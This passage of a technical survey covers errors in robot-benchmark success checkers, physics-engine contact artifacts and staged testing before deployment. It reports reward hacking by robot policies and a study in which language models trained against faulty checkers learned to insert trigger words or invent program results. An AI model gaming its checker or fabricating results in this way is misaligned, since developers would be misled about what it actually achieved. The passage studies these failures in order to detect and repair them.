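| **Untested, or depends on the setting** | Walking on elbows; Thompson's circuit | Pushing a can instead of placing it; moving the table; box surfing | |
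| **Effects not real** | Twitching swimmers | | Aircraft brake that overflowed |

The top left cell holds surprising competence, and the top right holds reward hacking. The swimmers are an example of simulator exploitation rather than reward hacking, because Sims wanted fast swimming. The aircraft brake fails both criteria, because its perfect score came from an arithmetic error that hid a dangerous force.

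The cases are disputed for different reasons. A test on a physical robot would largely settle the dispute over the elbow walk. Thompson's circuit requires only a decision about how many chips it has to work on, not another experiment. The pushed can requires both a physical test and a decision about whether "place" includes pushing.

Whether moving the table was legitimate depends on what the target represented. If it marked a spot in the room where a second robot would pick up the block, moving the table would deliver the block, though it would also move everything else on the table. If it marked a spot on the table, moving the table achieved nothing. The task was a benchmark for learning algorithms, so there was no practical need for the block to be in either place.

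Box surfing is likely to stay disputed. Rudner and Toner list it with simulator bugs that let robots move in physically impossible ways, while the team that trained the agents counts it as a stage of tool use. More tests of the agents would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already know how box surfing works.

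## Errors in automatic success checks

Developers compare robot policies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks. People cannot watch every attempt, so each task comes with a success checker, a short program that reads the simulator's state and marks the attempt as a success or a failure. A faulty checker can mark an exploit as a success or reject a good solution that the checker's author did not anticipate.

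*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names the two errors a success checker can make. A phantom success is an attempt that the checker marks as a success although the robot did not carry out the instruction, and a silent failure is one that it marks as a failure although the robot did. In one task the robot has to shake a bottle, but the checker accepts a robot that lifts the bottle 3 centimetres without shaking it. In another the robot has to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the checker rejects the attempt unless both bottles are at the centre of the table, which the instruction does not mention.

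These errors go unnoticed because developers mostly test checkers on scripted experts, programs written to do each task in one intended way. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, uses a starting position only if the scripted expert passes the checker from there. This test shows that the checker accepts one way of doing the task. A learned policy may stop halfway or use another method, and the expert's runs don't test whether the checker judges those cases correctly.

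### The mouse above the stand

Song and colleagues built SimAudit, a system in which a language model looks for differences between a task's instruction and its success checker. The model uses only the instruction to write down what the task requires, then uses only the checker's code to write down what the checker accepts. Where the two differ, it predicts up to four situations per task in which the checker will give the wrong verdict. It then writes a short program to create each situation in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible.

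One RoboTwin task is to put an object, such as a computer mouse, on a stand. The checker accepts any state in which the object is within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and the last command to each gripper was to open. It does not check the object's height or whether the object touches the stand. SimAudit's program grasped the mouse, carried it over the stand, raised it and sent the open command. One physics step later, the checker returned success while the gripper's fingers were still closed. The episode ended with the mouse in the gripper, 21 centimetres above the stand.

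A second model then looked at pictures of the scene, without seeing the code, and judged whether the robot had done the task. Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, SimAudit proposed 568 situations, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. The second model rejected about two-thirds of those, often because the situation could arise only if a program moved an object into place directly. After the team removed duplicates, 61 defects remained in 49 tasks, of which 40 were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures. Two people examined all 61 and agreed that each was a real defect. They found no real defects in a random sample of 50 rejected cases. The true number of defects could still be much higher, because the system could find defects only in the situations it proposed.

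In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the success check passes while the gripper still holds the object. When the team let those ten episodes continue and kept the open command active, the object ended up in the right place every time, usually after falling a few centimetres. But the check would also pass a policy that never let go and so left the task unfinished. The recordings can't distinguish this from a policy that was about to let go, because the benchmark stops recording at the first success.

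### Five causes

Song and colleagues sorted the defects by cause.

| Cause | Example | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Nothing tests whether the bottle was shaken | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | Both bottles must be at the centre of the table | 0 | 15 |
| Proxy signal | The gripper's command stands in for its fingers | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across a cup's rim counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
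| Transient success | A stack of blocks counts while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |

A proxy signal is the only cause that produces both false successes and false failures. RoboTwin's gripper commands run from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), and its checkers count a gripper as open only when the command is above 0.8. The mouse passed the check because the command rose above 0.8 before the fingers opened. In another task, a cup stood on its coaster and the arm had moved away, but the checker kept returning failure because the last command was 0.7.

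The team repaired each checker in three steps. First, it replaced stand-ins such as the gripper command with measurements of the physical state. Under the repaired rule, a gripper has released an object when its parts no longer exert force on it, so the held mouse does not count as released. Second, the team added any conditions that the instruction required but the checker lacked, and deleted any that the instruction did not mention. Third, it required success to last for one second. In one case, three blocks stacked with an overhang had passed the original checker and begun to fall within 60 milliseconds.

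The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 episodes by the scripted experts, and the team also tested them on the situations that had revealed the 61 defects. The expert episodes show that the repairs did not make the intended method fail, but they are a poor test of whether a repaired checker now rejects valid methods that nobody has tried. The original silent failures went unnoticed because they involved such methods.

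### How much the scores changed

The most common error differs between benchmarks. RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, had 17 phantom successes and one silent failure. Many of its tasks judge placement with the same few lines of code, which test only contact and horizontal distance. Fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander, and an upside-down mug under the spout counts as ready for coffee. RoboDojo had three phantom successes and nine silent failures, all nine from unstated requirements. For example, its checker rejects a figure 8 that the robot has rotated 180 degrees, although it looks the same either way. RoboTwin had 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures.

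The team scored the same attempts with the original and repaired checkers to measure how often published policies run into these defects. The attempts continued after the first recorded success, so a robot that let go a moment later still got credit.

| Benchmark | Policy | Original success | Repaired success | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% |
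| RoboTwin 2.0 | π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |
| RoboDojo | StarVLA (QwenOFT) | 0.9% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

The largest change, 9.1 per cent for VPP, was ten attempts out of 110. The RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo figures cover only tasks in which the audit had found a defect, so they overstate the effect on those benchmarks as a whole. The RoboTwin figures cover all 50 tasks. The repairs did not change the order of the policies on any of the three benchmarks.

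Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. In one task, the robot has to press a bell, and the original checker accepts a contact that the simulator reports across an air gap of up to 2 centimetres. With the repaired checker, the success rate of a model called X-VLA fell from 95 to 20 per cent, and that of π0.5 fell to zero. LingBot-VA kept all of its successes because it actually pressed the bell. In a task to place a stapler on a mat, Evo-1 went from no successes to succeeding in most attempts. The original checker had rejected its placements for being a few degrees off an angle that the instruction never specified.

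### A can thrown out of its basket

A checker can also read the final state correctly and still give a misleading result, because the simulator has undone what the robot did. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in which LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and RoboTwin recorded a failure.

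The team calls such an event a contact artifact, meaning motion that starts at a simulated contact and that neither the robot's contact nor gravity explains. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags an object that suddenly speeds up just after touching something. It then discards cases that a fall, or a push passed on through another object, could explain. On the can task, human raters judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flagged events that people checked were real artifacts, so there the tool is mainly useful for choosing episodes to review.

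LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five tasks that involve containers with thin walls, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures contained one. The artifacts also affected which attempts took place. RoboTwin skips a starting position if its scripted expert fails there. On the can task it skipped 22 positions, and in 16 of those the expert's attempt contained an artifact.

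The fault lies in how PhysX, RoboTwin's physics engine, measures the distance between two solid pieces. The calculation uses triangles, and the engine discards any triangle that it considers too thin to be reliable. If $u$ and $v$ are two sides of the triangle, measured in metres, it discards the triangle when

$$|u \times v|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19\times 10^{-7}$$

This rule is meant to discard thin triangles, but it also discards small ones. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres gives $(0.018 \times 0.018)^2 \approx 1.05\times 10^{-7}$, so the engine discards it although its shape is good. The pieces of a thin basket wall are small enough for this to happen. The calculation then stops early with the wrong answer, and the engine can report that the can is inside the wall. On the can task, the typical reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres when the two pieces were about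 15 millimetres apart. PhysX removes an overlap within a single step of 4 milliseconds, which for 21.5 millimetres takes a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

The other common engine, MuJoCo, removes overlaps across several steps. Zhou and colleagues found artifacts in only 2 of 400 episodes on one MuJoCo benchmark and 5 of 300 on another, all at speeds below 1.6 metres per second.

### What an exact replay can prove

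An artifact may appear in an episode that would have failed anyway. To test whether it caused the failure, Zhou and colleagues replay the episode with one setting changed. Their program rebuilds the starting scene and resends the recorded motor commands from the first physics step, because PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly once objects are touching. In a test on 96 failed episodes, every replay matched the recording to the last digit.

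The program then runs the replay again, this time limiting the speed at which PhysX may push the ejected object out of an overlap to 1 metre per second. The limit applies from 0.1 seconds before the artifact until 0.2 seconds after it. The replay is identical to the recording until the limit takes effect, so any later difference must come from the limit.

With this limit, 21 of the 40 failures became successes. Of 19 successes that also contained an artifact, 10 became failures. Many of those 19 were on the can task, where an ejected can sometimes landed back in the basket. LingBot-VA's overall success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent. As a control, the team applied the same limit to 133 episodes without artifacts, including those from a second model, HyVLA, and no outcome changed.

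Such a replay is strong evidence that the violent separation decided the outcome of a particular episode, given the commands the robot sent. It does not show what the policy would have done in a correct simulator, because it repeats the old commands even if the can is now somewhere else. The number of failures that become successes also depends on how the limit is applied. When the team kept the limit on every object until the end of the episode, 32 of the 40 failures became successes instead of 21.

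A change that rescues an episode also doesn't necessarily correct the underlying fault. On the can task, the longer-lasting limit rescued 18 of 21 failures, but making the can ten times heavier rescued 14, even though nothing was wrong with the engine's handling of mass. The timing of the change matters too. When the team applied the limit from the first physics step, it also rescued the can task's two failures that had no artifact, presumably because it altered ordinary contacts earlier in the episode.

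To find the fault, Zhou and colleagues therefore ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions. It returned all 20 of the false contacts they had traced. When they used the much smaller threshold from later versions of PhysX, $2^{-46}$, the code returned none of the false contacts and left four real contacts unchanged.

Exact replay could not confirm the repair, because the threshold also affects contacts while the robot is grasping, and the recorded commands soon led to a different scene. In new attempts, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times out of 100 in the repaired engine, which uses the smaller threshold, and 89 times out of 100 in the original. The number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. New attempts vary by chance. On the 83 starting positions that both runs shared, 8 attempts succeeded only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the original. The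 evidence from HyVLA is stronger. Its successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to one. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 719 times out of 780 in the repaired engine and 721 times in the original, so the repair did not make every task easier.

The repair may also make the benchmark a better guide to real performance. Five models ranked in the same order in the repaired engine as on a real robot, apart from one tie, whereas the original engine put the model that ranked fourth on the real robot first. This evidence is weak because some models with adjacent ranks on the real robot differed by only one success in 30.

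### Faults in the task itself

In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why some methods for making vision-language-action models run faster also raised their success rates on certain tasks. These methods save time by approximating the original model's calculations, so there was little reason to expect them to make a robot more skilful. The team plotted the paths of objects against the region that each checker accepts, read the code, and watched videos of the doubtful cases. They found 22 bugs in seven benchmarks, along with four design limitations, in which a benchmark worked as written but missed something important.

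In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A sped-up model knocked the bottle off the table without grasping it, and the checker recorded a success because the bottle rolled into the accepted region. In another task, the robot has to place a shoe on a mat. The original model put the shoe down facing right, and the checker rejected it because the scripted expert places shoes facing left.

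Both errors had favoured the faster models. Once the checker accepted shoes facing either way, the original model's success rate rose from 65 to 74 per cent and one sped-up version's rose from 68 to 69. For the bin, the team added a condition that the gripper must have held the bottle directly above the bin during the quarter of a second before it fell in. The sped-up model dropped from 28 to 22 per cent, while the original stayed at 24. The new condition fits an instruction to pick the bottle up and drop it, but it would also reject an accurate toss from one side, so the repaired check could count some successes as failures without anyone noticing.

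Some bugs were in the task setup. In a RoboCasa task about moving drinkware between two counters, the program sometimes chose the same counter as start and destination, so the attempt counted as a success before the robot moved. After Chen and colleagues corrected this, the success rate of the model π0.5 fell from 20 per cent to zero. In LIBERO-PRO, the policy received an instruction from an outdated file name to turn a stove on, but the checker required the stove to be off. Correcting such instructions raised the original model's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4 to 53.2 per cent.

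One design limitation was unrealistic weights. RoboTwin gives a hammer a mass of 1 gram and a fan 10 grams. When the team changed the fan to 600 grams, a grip near its edge that had previously held began to slip. One sped-up model's success rate fell from 61 to 33 per cent, while the original model's fell only from 40 to 38. The checker was correct in all of those attempts, but many of the successes it counted would not have been possible with a real fan.

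The two audits also found different faults in the checker for a task called "adjust bottle". Song and colleagues report that it never tests the bottle's orientation. Chen and colleagues report that it restricts which side of the table the bottle ends up on, although the instruction asks only for a grasp and a lift. Both can be right, but someone has to decide what "adjust" means before the checker can be repaired.

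### If the checker becomes the reward

None of these three audits trained a policy against a faulty checker, so they show that checkers misjudge trained policies but not that any policy learned to exploit those errors. A robot that stops just above a bell, for example, may have aimed badly.

But developers already use such checkers as rewards. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, points out that the simulator's success check was the only reward in *SimpleVLA-RL* and in a similar system, RIPT-VLA. The survey reports that researchers have shown language models learning to satisfy this kind of check without doing the task, but have not yet shown this in robots. The arm that moved its table instead of the block is a close example, since its program also measured only the block's position.

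A rare phantom success hardly affects a benchmark score, but training can make it common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of this problem in language models and concluded that the pattern of a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of failures and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of successes, entirely at random. If $r^*$ is one for a real success and zero for a real failure, the average reward is

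$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

If a check randomly accepts 10 per cent of failures and rejects 20 per cent of successes, a real success earns 0.8 on average and a real failure earns 0.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, which slows learning but still moves the policy in the right direction. With the mouse above the stand, the error is consistent, so the robot earns the full reward every time it sends the open command in the right area.

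Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts when it lowers the mouse onto the stand and in 95 per cent when it sends the open command while still above it. Training would favour the second method. The episode ends as soon as the checker returns success, so the policy would lose no reward for what happens next. A real mouse dropped from 21 centimetres would hit the stand at about 2 metres per second.

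Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors of this kind by training language models on long sums with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". A model learned to begin with that word and still did most of the arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. Another checker accepted any answer that contained "python". The model learned to write a program it could not run and make up the result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. These outcomes depended on how often the model already used the word and how much extra reward the word brought, and could not be predicted from the checker's error rate at the start of training.

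A checker that accepts too much can also stop a policy from improving, even if the policy hasn't found an exploit. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn from the differences in reward. In another of Egashira's experiments, the checker accepted answers that were close enough to the right one. Soon almost every answer earned the reward, so there were few differences left for the model to learn from. X-VLA could have the same problem with the bell. It already passes the original checker in 95 per cent of attempts, so training on that checker would do little to teach it to touch the bell.

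A checker that rejects valid successes may do less harm when the policy can easily switch to a method the checker accepts. When Egashira and colleagues rejected correct answers in one common format, the model dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. A robot could probably learn just as easily to send a gripper command of 0.9 instead of 0.7. The harm is greater when the checker rejects the only method a policy has. Evo-1 put the stapler on the mat in most attempts but received no credit. If reinforcement learning started from that policy with the same checker, every attempt would score zero until the robot happened to place the stapler at the unstated angle the checker required. Training would also tend to remove a valid method that nobody foresaw, because the reward would treat it as a failure.

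Wan and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of an improvement is real. Developers score the policy before and after training, both with the checker that supplied the reward and with a panel of others that the policy never trained on. They then divide the panel's gain by the training checker's gain:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

If success rises from 40 to 80 per cent under the training checker but only from 36 to 46 per cent under the panel, the ratio is 0.25, meaning the gain under the panel is a quarter of the gain under the training checker. The method works only if the panel's errors differ from the training checker's. If every checker on the panel used the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers, they would all count the mouse in mid-air as a success.

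## Testing a robot before deployment

A repaired checker gives an accurate success rate, but only for the conditions in the benchmark. A developer putting a robot in a kitchen also needs to know how the robot succeeds, and whether its strategy will still work when the drawers, lighting and friction are different. The table lists six kinds of test in a sensible order, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

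| Test | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting attempts by outcome | Wrong-object failures, phantom successes, damage on the way to a success | Outcomes nobody thought to label |
| Changing layouts and physics | Reliance on fixed positions or on one value of friction or mass | Errors that every version of the simulator shares |
| A second simulator | Reliance on one engine's contacts or motors | Errors common to both engines, and reward hacking that uses real physics |
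| Searching for failures | Rare combinations of conditions that make the robot fail | Exploits that the search counts as successes |
| Staged trials on hardware | Simulator exploitation | Rare exploits, and conditions absent from the trials |
| Monitoring in use | Problems in conditions nobody tested | Harm that happens too fast to stop or that no sensor detects |

### What a high benchmark score proves

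Most developers start with a benchmark score. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with written instructions. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a policy could score well on such benchmarks without the abilities the score is supposed to demonstrate. They built a network of 90 million parameters with no earlier training on robot data and no language encoder, so it cannot read instructions. On LIBERO, it instead looks up a learned code for each task.

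| Benchmark | Small network | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

The published results exclude policies tuned with reinforcement learning because the small network learns only by imitation. The team trained a separate network for each group of LIBERO tasks and reported the best of several saved versions, which slightly inflates the result. A policy that understands instructions would also score well on LIBERO, so the finding does not discredit any particular policy. But a near-perfect LIBERO score is no evidence that a robot will pick the right object when given a new instruction.

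Small gains in score are also weak evidence. Most papers publish only an average score, and Jiang and colleagues could prove statistical significance from those averages for just 19.8 per cent of claimed records on LIBERO. The share was 73.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, partly because fewer teams have reported results there and the scores are further apart.

### Sorting attempts by outcome

The easiest test uses attempts the developer already has. Luo and colleagues sorted an initial policy's attempts by outcome to check a reward before training, and a developer can sort a finished policy's attempts the same way. The successes need sorting too, since a robot can reach the goal and break something on the way.

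*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight limits to each recorded attempt by 24 policies on LIBERO and RoboCasa365, without changing the tasks or the success checks. Three of the limits cap contact forces at 200 newtons. The robot breaks the other five if it moves an object the task doesn't name by more than 5 millimetres, tilts a carried object by more than 15 degrees, lets it slip 2 centimetres in the grip, exceeds 87 newton metres of joint torque, or hits its own body. A set of rules turns a limit off when the task requires breaking it, as when the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

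Fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90 per cent of LIBERO attempts but broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 per cent of attempts. On RoboCasa365, each policy broke a limit in between 38 and 56 per cent of its successful attempts. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, at 81.9 per cent, but ranked sixth out of nine for staying within the limits.

Counting violations treats a contact of 201 newtons like one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore also measured how far each attempt went past a limit. For a measured value $x$, a limit $\ell$ and a severe level $s$, which is usually twice the limit, the depth is

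$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ x-\ell)}{s-\ell}\right)$$

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 400 or more scores 1. An attempt gets the score of its worst violation. The two measures can rank models differently. On RoboCasa365, the model π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3 per cent of all attempts, but the highest average depth.

These figures depend on the simulator and on the limits the team chose. MuJoCo smooths out brief impacts, so the contact forces partly depend on how the engine models contact. The 200-newton ceiling comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for contact between robots and people, although no people appear in these scenes. Moderate changes to the limits mostly left the policies in a similar order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. In a small pilot on a real arm, which covered only two of the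 eight kinds of limit, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe. With so few successes, the true share could be from about 6 to 34 per cent.

People can find outcomes that are not on the list by watching the attempts with the highest rewards and a random sample from every group, including the clean successes. Someone who watched the Lego-flipping arm's highest-scoring attempts would have noticed the problem within seconds.

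### Changing layouts and physics

A policy can also score well by relying on things that stay fixed in the test. CALVIN is a benchmark in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks, and its score is the average number completed. During training the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but in the standard test they always start in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues placed them at random within the training range and changed nothing else, the score of the model X-VLA fell from 4.17 to 3.14. The scores of two older models fell by 0.75 and 0.50. The robots had seen block positions like these in training, so unfamiliar conditions cannot explain the drops.

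On LIBERO, drawing new starting states from the same narrow conditions changed the success rates of three policies by less than one percentage point. The policies had not memorised individual test cases, so a developer who only adds more cases of the same kind will probably find no new problems.

SimplerEnv is a benchmark whose stacking task uses one fixed camera. When Jiang and colleagues put the target block on top of another block instead of on the table, the two higher-scoring policies did much worse. Depth is hard to judge from a single camera, and the researchers suspect that the policies act as if every block sits on the table. If so, the policies had learned a shortcut that fails when the block is raised.

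Developers can vary mass, friction and motor delay in the same way. A gait that stops working when friction falls by a tenth probably depends too closely on one value to be safe on a real floor. But these changes don't alter the engine's own calculations. Zhou and colleagues put RoboTwin's simulated can at 300 resting positions in its basket, all near one from which the PhysX engine had thrown it out. PhysX threw the can out from 91 per cent of them. Making the can ten times heavier, or having the engine spend more iterations on each contact, lowered this only to 90 per cent. MuJoCo, with its default settings, threw the can out from 5 per cent.

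### Running the policy in a second simulator

Testing in a second engine would have shown at once that something was wrong with the can's ejection, which would have seemed robust to a developer who varied only the can's mass. The developer could not tell from the disagreement which engine was at fault, and whether engines disagree depends on their settings. MuJoCo normally removes an overlap over about 20 milliseconds. When Zhou and colleagues shortened this to 8 milliseconds, MuJoCo threw the can out from 42 per cent of the positions.

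In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much changing simulators affects a humanoid robot's performance. They trained policies to copy 14 human motions and tested them in MuJoCo, which none of the policies had trained in. An attempt failed if the average distance between the robot's body parts and their targets ever exceeded half a metre. Policies trained in three other simulators at once had a success rate 52.8 per cent higher than policies trained in IsaacSim alone, so much of what a policy learns in one simulator evidently does not carry over to another.

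Lei and colleagues also prove that training on a blend of simulators gives a tighter upper bound on the sim-to-real gap than training on any single one, provided that real physics is closer to some blend than to the best individual simulator. This condition may not hold if all the simulators make the same mistake. For example, if they all treat a flexible arm as rigid, no blend of them will simulate its bending.

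For the same reason, passing in a second simulator can be weak evidence that a policy is robust. *UniLab* (2026) reports moving policies in both directions between two simulators. Success stayed at 100 per cent for walking, dancing and a wall flip, and dropped noticeably only for a shuttle run. Either the policies were robust or the simulators were too similar for the test to reveal much. A developer can check whether two simulators differ enough by first running a known exploit, such as the twitching swimmer, in both. If it works equally well in each, testing in the second simulator won't reveal that kind of fault.

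Failure in a second simulator is not conclusive either. In *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent builds a set of robot tools in one simulator and then uses them in another, which stands in for a real robot and whose code and state the agent cannot inspect. The tools began with a success rate near zero, but after further rounds of revision the system reached an average of 85 per cent on a long barcode-scanning task. A developer who discarded the tools after the first result would have lost a workable approach. However, once developers revise a policy against the second simulator, that simulator becomes part of training, and they need a third for an independent check.

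No change of engine will catch reward hacking that relies on ordinary physics, such as flipping the Lego brick.

### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely produce unusual conditions. If one layout in a thousand makes a robot fail, 300 random layouts have about a 26 per cent chance of including one. An adversarial search looks for such layouts deliberately.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for scenes in which a robot's policy fails. An algorithm called CMA-ES proposes object positions, backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. Another step repairs proposals that would make the task meaningless, and the robot then attempts the task several times in each scene. The search keeps an archive of scenes sorted by the policy's internal response to them, much as Cully's team kept the best gait of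 each type. A new scene counts as progress only if it produces a higher failure rate than earlier scenes with a similar response, which steers the search toward many kinds of failure instead of small variations on one.

The search excludes scenes in which the policy always fails, since the task might be impossible there. This avoids useless results but could also hide a real weakness. If a robot always opens the wrong drawer when that drawer is slightly ajar, the search would exclude that scene. A developer could instead keep such scenes and check whether a person steering the robot can complete the task.

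*RedVLA* (2026) gives examples of what this kind of testing finds. A robot told to open a middle drawer kept pushing with a contact force above 100 newtons while an open bottom drawer blocked it. Another turned on a stove and put a book on the burner. The SafeVLA-Bench limit would have allowed a push of 150 newtons, so what counts as a discovery depends partly on the limits testers choose.

The bigger weakness is what the search tries to maximise. If it looks for attempts that the success checker marks as failures, it will avoid phantom successes, because the checker marks those as successes. The developer can instead have it maximise something an exploit would produce, such as force, movement of objects not named in the task, or disagreement between two checkers. Even then, finding 50 failures in 1,000 attempts doesn't mean the robot will fail 5% of the time in use, because the search chose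 conditions likely to make it fail.

Layout is a good place to start the search because it mattered in two studies whose results for appearance differed. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that changes in layout and appearance reduced the safety of policies far more than ordinary changes in wording did. But in real-arm trials reported in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), changes in appearance such as blur and coloured light reduced success the least, and unfamiliar objects reduced it the most. Both results could be right, because one study measured safety and the other success, and they changed the scenes in different ways.

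### How well simulated results predict real ones

All the tests so far can run in simulation, so their value depends on how well simulated results match real ones. The *Practical Recipe* team compared five policies in three simulators and on a real arm, using nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. They ranked the policies separately under four kinds of change and measured how closely each simulator's ranking matched the real one. For $n$ policies, with $d_i$ the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, the rank correlation is

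$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

An identical order gives 1 and a reversed order gives −1. With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9.

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

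A simulator can predict how policies will rank on a real robot under one kind of change but not under another. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but when the appearance changed, it gave second place to a policy that came last on the real arm.

These correlations are less precise than they look. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those would give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so a single column could reach that level by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The team also made only five real attempts for each policy, task and kind of change, which over nine tasks gives at most 45 for each policy and kind of change. Two policies whose success rates differ by 10 points could easily swap ranks if the team repeated the trials.

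Tuning the policies on a little data from REALM raised its average correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched those on the real arm less well than with no tuning, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. Tuning also makes the tested policy slightly different from the one that will run on the robot.

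Even a simulator that ranks policies well can give the wrong success rate. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports that the model π0 stacked dishes in 34 per cent of simulated attempts and 100 per cent of real ones. The rates were 64 and 100 per cent for π0.5, and 0 and 40 per cent for GR00T N1.6. The simulator correctly ranked GR00T N1.6 last, but a rule that rejected any policy below 50 per cent in simulation would also have rejected π0, which never failed in the real trials.

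Simulation can help developers choose which version of a policy to try on hardware. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that a policy for packing soft toys succeeded most often after 5,000 rounds of training and much less often by 7,000, both in simulation and on a real robot. For routing a rope, however, success rates in the standard simulator IsaacLab had a correlation of only 0.24 with success rates on the real robot.

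These comparisons measure average success and don't test directly for exploits. A simulator could rank five policies perfectly even if one of them relied on a false contact.

### Staged trials on hardware

Only a test on a physical robot can show whether a strategy depends on faulty simulated physics. *Booster Lab* (2026), a training system for humanoids, tests each policy in MuJoCo, then in a second simulator, Webots, and finally on hardware. The Webots stage uses the same robot model and software interface as the real machine, so it can catch interface mistakes like the wrong frequency limit on the robotic fish.

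The hardware trials can also be split into stages. A robot might start at low speed with soft copies of the objects, move on to real objects at full speed behind a barrier, and finish in the intended workplace with a person holding a stop button. Slow trials protect people and equipment, but they can miss problems that appear only at full speed. They can also make a good strategy fail if it depends on moving fast, such as catching a falling peg. Developers should therefore use the slow stage to check for obvious danger and base their estimates on trials under working conditions.

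How many trials are enough depends on how rare an exploit has to be. Suppose a robot shows no exploit in $n$ independent trials. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the trials leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a robot shows no exploit in 40 trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its exploit rate is 7.2 per cent. The limit falls to 1.0 per cent after 300 trials without an exploit, and to 0.1 per cent after about 3,000. If one exploit appears in 300 trials, the limit is about 1.6 per cent. A robot that does a task 50 times a day with an exploit rate of 1 per cent would use the exploit every other day on average, so even 300 trials without an exploit may not be enough for a robot used in a home.

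The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. A team might run ten trials in each of four room layouts. If an exploit depends entirely on the layout, the ten trials in each room repeat one observation, and the team has tested only four cases. The formula then gives a limit of 53 per cent of layouts instead of 7.2 per cent of trials. Forty layouts with one trial each would be much stronger evidence for the same amount of work.

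Running more trials does not reveal failures in conditions that the test leaves out. Suppose a robot opens the wrong drawer whenever another drawer is already ajar, which happens in 10 per cent of its real work. If every trial starts with all the drawers closed, the robot could pass 3,000 trials and still fail in that 10 per cent. Any limit on the failure rate calculated from the trials applies only to the mix of conditions from which the developer drew them.

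Testers also have to check how a robot does a task, as well as whether it succeeds. In the drawer experiment, policies trained on Robometer's scores kept their fault on the real arm. Their success rate still rose, so a team that recorded only success and failure would have missed the fault.

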